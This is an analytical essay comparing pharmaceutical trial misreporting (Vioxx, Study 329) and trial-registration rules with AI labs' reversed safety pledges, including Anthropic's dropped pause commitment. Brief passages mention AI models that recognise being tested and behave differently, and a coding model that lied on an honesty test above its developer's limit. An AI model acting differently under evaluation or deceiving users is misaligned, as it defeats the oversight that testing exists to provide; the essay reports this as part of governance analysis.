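Lawsuits also exposed how Merck had handled deaths in two trials of Vioxx for Alzheimer's disease and memory problems. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) studied company papers that one of them had first read while working for a plaintiff's lawyer. The published articles reported the number of deaths without a statistical test and called the drug "well tolerated". Merck's own analysis in April 2001 had found significantly more deaths among patients taking Vioxx, and the company was slow to tell the FDA, according to the summary in *Reporting bias in medical research*. So the FDA, despite its wide powers, depended on Merck to send it the analysis.

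In November 2004 Merck's chief executive told a Senate committee that, until the last trial, the combined data had shown no difference in confirmed heart events between Vioxx and placebo. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled the placebo-controlled trials and found that, by June 2001, patients on Vioxx were 35% more likely to have died or had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (Medical Xpress, 2009). The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Ross counted deaths from any cause and events that nobody had formally confirmed. Merck rejected the analysis. Ross and colleagues had the data only because of the Vioxx litigation, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*

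Merck finally stopped selling Vioxx because of a trial it ran itself. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the results, and Merck stopped it early when heart attacks and strokes rose. A company's own trial can still produce results that hurt the company if its design leaves no room to avoid them.

Merck denied wrongdoing, and one of its employees, Heinley (2006), called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*. In 2011 the company agreed to pay $950 million and plead guilty to selling a misbranded drug, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. Of that, $628 million settled civil allegations, including that Merck had made false statements about the drug's safety for the heart.

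### Study 329 and the outcomes nobody had planned

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil or Seroxat) on adolescents in Study 329. The researchers randomly assigned 275 adolescents to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older drug), or a placebo. In a 2001 article, they concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

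In a 1998 internal memo obtained by CMAJ (2004), staff at the company acknowledged that paroxetine had done no better than placebo. They advised that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to say the drug had not been shown to work, and planned to publish the positive data. A GSK spokeswoman replied that the memo's conclusion was inappropriate and didn't fit the facts.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial by following its protocol, the plan the company wrote before the trial began. The protocol named two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine didn't beat the placebo on any of them. On a 52-point depression scale, average scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The 1.6-point difference could easily have been due to chance, and it was smaller than the four points the protocol had set as the smallest worthwhile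 difference.

The 2001 article reported success on four other outcomes, none of which was in the protocol. According to the company's full report on the trial, these outcomes came from an analysis plan written before anyone knew which treatment each patient had taken. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never got it.

The count of suicidal or self-injuring patients also changed, from five on paroxetine and one on placebo in the article, to seven and one in the company's full report, to 11 and two in the reanalysis. The difference arose partly because the company had coded most such events as "emotional lability", and partly from including the weeks when patients were coming off the drug.

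These counts involve judgement, and Le Noury and colleagues disclose that two of the reanalysts had worked as experts for people suing GSK, so the recoded harms should be discounted somewhat too. The finding that paroxetine didn't work is much more reliable, because their efficacy figures matched those in the company's own report. GSK had also approved their analysis plan in advance. It gave them about 77,000 pages of patient records, but only through a remote system so slow that one person effectively had to do the reading, and they checked the records of 93 of the 275 patients.

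The FDA had reached a similar view of the drug's benefits 13 years earlier. In 2002 the officer who reviewed the study wrote that it "should be considered as a failed trial" (quoted in Doshi, 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*). That year American doctors wrote more than two million prescriptions of paroxetine for children and adolescents, according to New York's attorney general, who sued GSK. The FDA had never approved the drug for these patients, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses. They were still relying on the article about Study 329, a trial that GSK's marketing credited with showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

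GSK paid $3 billion in 2012 to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents, but the journal that published Study 329 attached no warning to the article until September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and the journal had still not retracted the article by April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

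### The checks on a trial today

A company that starts a drug trial must now pass several checks, some of which journals and lawmakers added in response to cases like these.

Before the first patient enrols, a drug company enters the trial in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, naming the main outcome and when it will be measured. Leading medical journals helped bring this about in 2004 by announcing that they would refuse to publish new trials that had not been registered in advance. A US law of 2007 then made registration compulsory for most drug trials after the earliest stage. If Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, had been registered this way, any reader could have seen that the four outcomes it reported as successes were not among those named in advance.

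The same law requires the company to post its results on the register, usually within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them. The company can ask for a delay if the FDA hasn't yet approved the drug. GSK already had to post the results of all its trials, so Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) could analyse the complete set in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, rather than only the trials the company had chosen to publish.

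When a drug company applies for approval, it gives the FDA data on each patient, and the agency's statisticians rerun the main analysis and try others. The FDA was doing this well before Vioxx. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, long worked mainly from companies' own analyses and only began a pilot with raw patient data in 2022.

FDA inspectors also visit some of the clinics that ran the trial and compare patients' charts with what the company submitted, because a company's data can leave out adverse events. In Study 329, for example, Le Noury and colleagues found 159 adverse events in the forms of 31 patients on paroxetine, but the company's listing for the same patients had only 136.

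A company that fails to register a trial or post its results can face fines of more than $10,000 a day, and one that misleads the FDA risks prosecution. The 2007 law also let the FDA order safety studies and new warnings for drugs already on sale, which it had no power to do with Vioxx. The agency received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but Vioxx's label carried no warning about them until April 2002, according to the dates in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*.

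### Do companies comply, and did the results change?

Compliance with the reporting rule has been patchy. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported by the time of the study. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they have staff for the job and more to fear from the FDA, although the agency had not fined anyone.

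The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from US government-funded trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand, two of 25 (8%) did.

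The drop is too large to be chance, but registration may not account for all of it. Ordinary care for heart disease had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. In *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials*, Martin Plöderl describes a similar decline in which the antidepressant fluoxetine's benefit for children shrank to almost nothing in later trials. Plöderl lists preregistration as one possible cause among several, including patients guessing which treatment they had received. If registration explains much of the fall in the heart trials, much of the earlier success came from researchers' freedom to choose an outcome after the trial, and publicly funded researchers used that freedom too.

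### Why the company's honesty matters less

The full report on Study 329 compared the drugs on 28 measures. A drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking significantly better than placebo on any one measure. If the 28 measures were independent, it would have a 51% chance of looking better on at least one. (Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower.) A company that could choose its outcome after seeing the results could therefore announce success for about half of its useless drugs. Even if it also announced success for every drug that worked, the likelihood ratio of an announcement would be only about 2, enough to raise belief that the drug works from 50% to 66%.

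Now suppose the company has to name one outcome in advance, and its trial is large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, as Study 329 was designed to be. The ratio becomes 0.80 / 0.025, or 32, and belief rises to 97%. This result doesn't depend on the company's candour, so a trial from a company with a bad record can still be worth believing, provided that somebody can confirm which outcome the company named and that the data are real. The register shows the named outcome, and the FDA checks the data through reanalysis and inspections.

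The procedure protects some claims better than others. A company can't register a side effect it hasn't thought of, so evidence of harms still depends heavily on how honestly and carefully the company records and labels them. Registration also doesn't stop a company from openly planning a comparison that flatters its drug. Regulators can also have the data and still misinterpret them. The FDA had VIGOR's results before the journal published them, but the idea that naproxen protected the heart still seemed plausible for years.

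### What frontier AI lacks

Drug companies accept this scrutiny because they can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. No American agency has to approve a frontier AI model before its release, so a lab can withhold its raw test results and still release the model. Outside evaluators work with some labs, but on terms the labs have agreed to.

Medicine also has outcomes that nearly everyone accepts. Doctors may argue about a depression scale, but they can usually tell whether a patient has had a heart attack. AI researchers can't wait to count catastrophes, so they use substitutes, such as how well a model answers virology questions, and disagree about what score would mean danger. Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because its own capability levels were ambiguous. Until researchers agree on what to measure, a lab that registered its tests in advance would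 still have a lot of freedom to decide what counted as passing.

Repeating a test is in some ways easier for AI than for drugs. Rerunning an evaluation can take hours instead of years, and it requires no patients. But an outsider needs the same version of the model with the same safeguards, and labs often change both. Paroxetine was the same molecule in 2015 as in 1994, so a reanalysis two decades late could still matter to doctors. Unlike drugs, some AI models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

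Registration would be the easiest part to copy. Without any new law, a lab could publish its list of tests and pass marks before it has a finished model, then report every result. The journals' rule worked without a law because drug companies wanted the prestige of publishing in a leading journal, and editors could reject their papers. Labs publish their own system cards, so no editor can reject one for leaving out a test.

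## What have AI labs promised and then reversed?

AI labs' promises have no public register like the one that lets anyone see when a drug company posts its trial results late. Journalists, campaign groups and a few academics keep their own records instead, and many of them have firm views on how labs should behave.

The table lists the main cases by date and classifies each as an open change, a silent change, a missed promise (a breach of a rule still in force) or a false statement.

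| Date | Lab | Earlier position | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Encourages its researchers to publish (2015) | Withholds technical details of GPT-4 | Open change |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Bans military uses | Deletes the ban while rewriting its usage policy | Silent change |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | 20% of computing power for long-term safety (2023) | Disbands the main team, later restates the pledge more broadly | Missed promise (disputed) |
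| May 2024 | OpenAI | Ties departing staff's equity to a ban on criticism | Drops the terms; chief executive denies having known | Possible false statement |
| November 2024 | Meta | Bans military uses of its Llama models | Opens them to US defence agencies | Open change |
| February 2025 | Google | Will not build AI weapons (2018) | Deletes the pledge | Partly silent change |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards that don't depend on rivals (2023) | May adjust them if a rival releases a riskier model | Open change |
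| August 2025 | xAI | Will not release models that lie too often | Releases one above its own limit | Missed promise (disputed) |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Is a non-profit (2015) | Turns its business into a public benefit corporation | Open change |
| February 2026 | Google | Tests models again after large improvements | Relies on old tests for what may have been a new model | Possible false statement |
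| February 2026 | Anthropic | Will pause if safeguards aren't ready | Drops the commitment | Open change |

When a lab openly changes a promise or fails to meet one, that is mostly evidence about its reliability. Changing a promise without saying so, or making a false statement, is also evidence about its honesty, and so gives more reason to doubt what the lab next reports about its own tests.

### Changes the labs announced

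In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. This was weaker than a promise to publish everything, but readers could reasonably expect an open laboratory. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the model's size, design or training data in the technical report.

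OpenAI had given the safety reason before. It warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, and in 2019 it released its GPT-2 model in stages for fear of misuse. But the competitive reason departed from its founding statement, which had described OpenAI's research as "free from financial obligations".

OpenAI's corporate structure changed for similar reasons. In 2015 donors committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. By 2019 it had decided it needed billions for computing power, so it set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The non-profit still appoints the corporation's board.

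The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring only after the company made 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The most important, in the group's view, is that directors making decisions about safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI gave up the structure it had promised, but it put part of the original promise into an agreement with two state governments, which is harder to abandon than a statement on a website.

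In April 2025 OpenAI loosened its safety framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, the company would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the same revision, OpenAI moved the risk that models might manipulate people's opinions out of the framework and into its other policies.

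Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes. But the new clause is less of a retreat than it may sound. For the most dangerous level of capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because the clause states its conditions in advance, it also resembles the excusable defaults that lenders to governments anticipate. Anyone who reads it can take those conditions into account when deciding how much to rely on the promise. If OpenAI later used the clause openly and met all four conditions, it would hardly be breaking that promise. The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold.

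The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer for the institute's index complained that labs need not apply their rules strictly when their competitors don't.

Meta has also qualified its support for open models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had said before that Meta might keep a dangerous model closed, so this is more a change of emphasis than a broken promise.

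### Changes that readers had to find

Google made its pledge on weapons in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Its new AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. Two senior executives, one of them the head of Google DeepMind, introduced the new version in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. They did not mention that the weapons pledge had been removed. Journalists discovered this by comparing the two versions.

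Google announced that it had revised its principles but left out the most controversial part of the revision, though an attentive reader might have guessed it from the reasons Google gave. Zhu found the same pattern in about a third of the changes to safety frameworks.

In January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. It said the rewrite made the policy clearer. After The Intercept, a news site, noticed the deletion, OpenAI explained that it still banned using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity.

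The way the change was made should worry readers, because a company that describes a deletion as a clarification has given people a reason to check its summaries, including those of test results, against the full text. The decision to work with armed forces is not itself evidence that a lab misreports its safety tests, and many people think it was right. Meta was more open when it made its Llama models available to American defence agencies and contractors in November 2024, because it announced the decision itself.

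### Did OpenAI break its pledge of computing power?

OpenAI's 20% pledge is hard to classify because the company worded it loosely. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years on superintelligence alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than humans under control. Compute means computing power, mostly specialized chips. OpenAI set up a new team, Superalignment, as its main bet on the problem, and wrote that it expected many other teams to contribute.

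In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about six unnamed people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

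On-the-record statements give the anonymous accounts some support. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, less than a year after announcing it.

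When five senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices that summer, it replied that it would continue to uphold the promise. It now described the promise as spending 20% of its computing resources on safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that "as we said last july", the company was committed to allocating at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

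Altman's statement differed somewhat from what OpenAI had said the previous July. OpenAI had expected many teams to take part, so Altman's critics can't fairly say that the whole 20% belonged to one team. But the original purpose was superintelligence alignment, whereas "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", which matter a great deal when a company is growing fast. Suppose OpenAI spread the 20% evenly over four years while its total computing power doubled every year. In the fourth year, the pledge would take up only about 0.6% of the company's computing power.

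The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge as originally worded, though outsiders couldn't confirm it without figures for what the company had spent. What happened to the Superalignment team is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was unreliable, at least towards the people it had recruited with the pledge. The restatement is also relevant to OpenAI's honesty, because redefining a promise while claiming to uphold it makes a breach harder to notice.

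### When a lab judges its own compliance

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a much more precise rule. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how the company published a complete safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%.

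xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models can act on their own, which arguably makes lying more dangerous. The timing is also difficult to excuse. Competition can wear down a sincere promise over several years, but xAI must have been close to releasing this model when it published the rule. If it wanted to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into the framework.

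A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI said the requirement was ambiguously worded and was meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it describes one of the dangers of such a model as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the requirement itself, which covers large-scale use inside the company, doesn't include that condition, so the critics' reading is better. OpenAI was also responsible for fixing the ambiguity before the release. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a disagreement like this before a model ships.

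These cases suggest that precise rules are easier to enforce in public but don't bind a lab that interprets them itself. The cases are mainly evidence about labs' reliability. They would also be evidence about honesty if a lab had adopted its narrow reading only after seeing the test result, but outsiders usually can't find that out.

### Statements that may have been false

Google may have said something false that would bear more directly on safety claims than anything about weapons. On 12 February 2026 the company upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance.

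A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further tests by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this newer model.

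If so, Google misdescribed which model it had tested. But the only evidence is the timing and the large jump in scores, and letting the same model reason for longer can also raise its scores. Google had published its report on an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only after the model's release, which was a missed promise but not a false statement.

The other case concerns OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI (2024) wrote to a departing employee that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep equity they had already earned. The release prohibited disparaging statements meant to harm OpenAI's reputation and required the employee to keep its terms secret. It allowed the employee to give information to government agencies, but whistleblowers still complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI that the agreements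 might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision embarrassing and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Business Insider reports that Vox then published an April 2023 document showing that Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that held employees' equity.

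The signature shows only that Altman had a chance to know about the terms. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. If his denial was true, the episode is evidence of poor management rather than dishonesty. But Altman was not the only person responsible. The 2024 letter had a signature block for Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, who wrote the company's reassuring reply to the senators a few months later.

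Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", a spokesperson said, according to NBC Los Angeles. This reversal was for the better, but OpenAI made it only after the press had found the terms.

The agreements also made insiders' silence less informative. Normally, if dozens of researchers leave a lab and none of them criticizes its safety work, that is mild evidence that the work is sound. The evidence is much weaker if each of them could lose a fortune by speaking. Readers in early 2024 who were reassured by the lack of complaints were overconfident, through no fault of their own. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement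 agreement.

### How often do labs keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* starts from a fixed set of promises, so it can show how often labs break them, which a list of only broken promises can't. Wang, Klyman and their co-authors turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They covered the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

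The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, with an average of 17% or 23%, depending on how one scores Palantir, which the paper treats inconsistently. They also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%).

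These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reason not to publish. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct undermined the same goal. For example, Meta earned the point on protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often companies kept their word, and could be too high or too low.

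OpenAI has the longest list of reversals in the table, but it also ranked first for published evidence of meeting its White House commitments, which suggests that reliability is not a single quality. One of the five questions it failed was whether it empowered its trust and safety teams. That fits the complaints about computing power, although only two of the 16 companies passed that question.

Companies most often met the commitments that already served their interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. OpenAI kept a promise by doing so, since Altman had announced in August 2024 that the company was working on such an agreement.

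For the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing and "restore credibility of commitments". It still gave Anthropic's safety framework the best grade, a B-, because the reviewers thought it the most detailed. The recommendation doesn't show whether anyone believes Anthropic's risk reports less. The institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

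### Who compiles the record?

Many of the people who collect labs' reversals want stricter regulation, so their lists also deserve some skepticism. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, compares what companies say with what they do. It includes a real change, OpenAI's move away from being a non-profit. But it also counts lobbying against a particular bill as inconsistent with supporting regulation, though a company can favour safety rules and oppose a badly written one. And it lists Altman's softer recent tone about AI's dangers as if it were a broken promise, when he may have changed his mind.

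According to Fortune (2025), the *OpenAI Files*, a large collection of concerns about the company, comes from two non-profit watchdogs that call for reforms. One of them, the Midas Project, also tracked the disputes over xAI, Google and GPT-5.3-Codex, so a complaint that appears in both the *OpenAI Files* and the Midas Project's tracking does not come from two independent sources.

The Future of Life Institute has interests of its own. Its president, Max Tegmark, criticized OpenAI's clause about rivals, and one of the index's reviewers runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

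The compilers' interests matter little when anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. They matter more when the compilers choose cases and suggest motives, and they probably make kept promises seem rarer than they are.

The most costly promise a lab has kept is one of Anthropic's. The company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the index. A lab that cared only about revenue probably wouldn't have done that. But when journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use didn't violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

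## How did AI safety specialists respond when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment?

Anthropic's pause commitment mattered more to AI safety specialists than to most people. They knew it existed, and some had defended or joined the company partly because of it. They also read the labs' technical reports, so their reactions are some evidence of whether people who stop believing a lab's promises also stop believing its findings.

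### What Anthropic had promised

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not put in place the safeguards their abilities required. It promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and said it expected its most immediate commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints".

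Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as it could. But it wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic also drew attention to the promise. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement supporting the British government's call for such policies, described the pause commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

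Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. The following spring, version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a "public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote near the end now let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It argued that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", which is close to the excuse it had rejected in 2023. Anthropic would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

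In version 2.0, a careless competitor was enough to trigger the exception, which had previously required a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's list of the most notable changes in that version doesn't mention this. The new condition was in a footnote, so people who relied on the opening summary would not have known that the pause commitment had become conditional 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

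### What changed in February 2026, and why

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Earlier versions required Anthropic to protect its most capable future models against theft by hostile governments, but this is now only a recommendation to the industry.

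Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when every competitor close to having one can show that its safeguards are strong, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither covers a close race against careless competitors, when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a requirement to publish risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance group GovAI, say the company didn't weaken any safeguard already in use.

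Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't keep the world safe if it pauses on its own. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that his main goals were to push companies to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of them. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. But he thought Anthropic might reach the next thresholds within two years,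 and saw no way to build the required defences in that time without stopping development, possibly for years.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to pause, so its staff had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't. He expects honest risk reports to be easier to write now that a worrying conclusion has less severe consequences.

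If he is right, dropping the promise could make Anthropic's next reassurance more believable. In the earlier worked example, pressure had made a lab careless, and a listener was 77% confident in a model the lab called safe. Suppose the threat of a pause was that pressure, and dropping the commitment removed it. The listener's confidence would rise to 82% if competition makes most labs break such promises, but fall to 73% if the labs that break them are mainly strategic ones.

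This is only a partial defence, because a lab that needs revenue still has a reason to find its models safe. That incentive also casts some doubt on findings Anthropic made under the old policy. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The incentive was probably weak here, since crossing the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to explain how it was managing the risk of misalignment, and it published a report on much the same subject anyway.

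### Had Anthropic really bound itself?

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that people could easily think it was binding. He wishes the original policy hadn't suggested that so strongly. His critics reply that Anthropic's own staff encouraged that impression.

Much of the argument was on social media and the forum LessWrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the reactions on 1 April 2026. One of the main critics he quotes is Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some told him they were "ready to pause" if they couldn't secure their systems against state-backed hackers.

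These conversations were private, but one exchange is public. A critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That reading is possible, but people rarely defend a rule so firmly if they expect its author to remove it.

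The critics' best evidence comes from Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports the new policy. Thomas thinks Habryka's use of the Hubinger exchange is unfair, but he concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He says this reflected poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. He had little to gain by admitting this, so his admission is more believable than a critic's accusation or a company denial.

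AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when the company had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas replied that there was no single moment, but that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 from January 2025. Yet in May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

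This overlap bears on Anthropic's honesty as well as its reliability. For about a year, outsiders were relying on a promise that some people inside the company already expected to loosen, although companies often discuss changes they never make and can't announce every draft. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that while the promise was in force, Anthropic used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments might have considered stricter ones. Thomas accepts that the promise played some role in recruitment, but says the aim was to get such voluntary rules written into law, not to use them as a substitute for law.

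### An earlier dispute about the frontier

This was the second time Anthropic had disappointed some specialists. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, says employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier", meaning that it wouldn't release models more capable than anyone else's. They offered this as a reason to worry less about Anthropic joining the race. When the company's models reached the frontier, Bloom says, its defenders pointed instead to the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose pause commitment Anthropic has since dropped.

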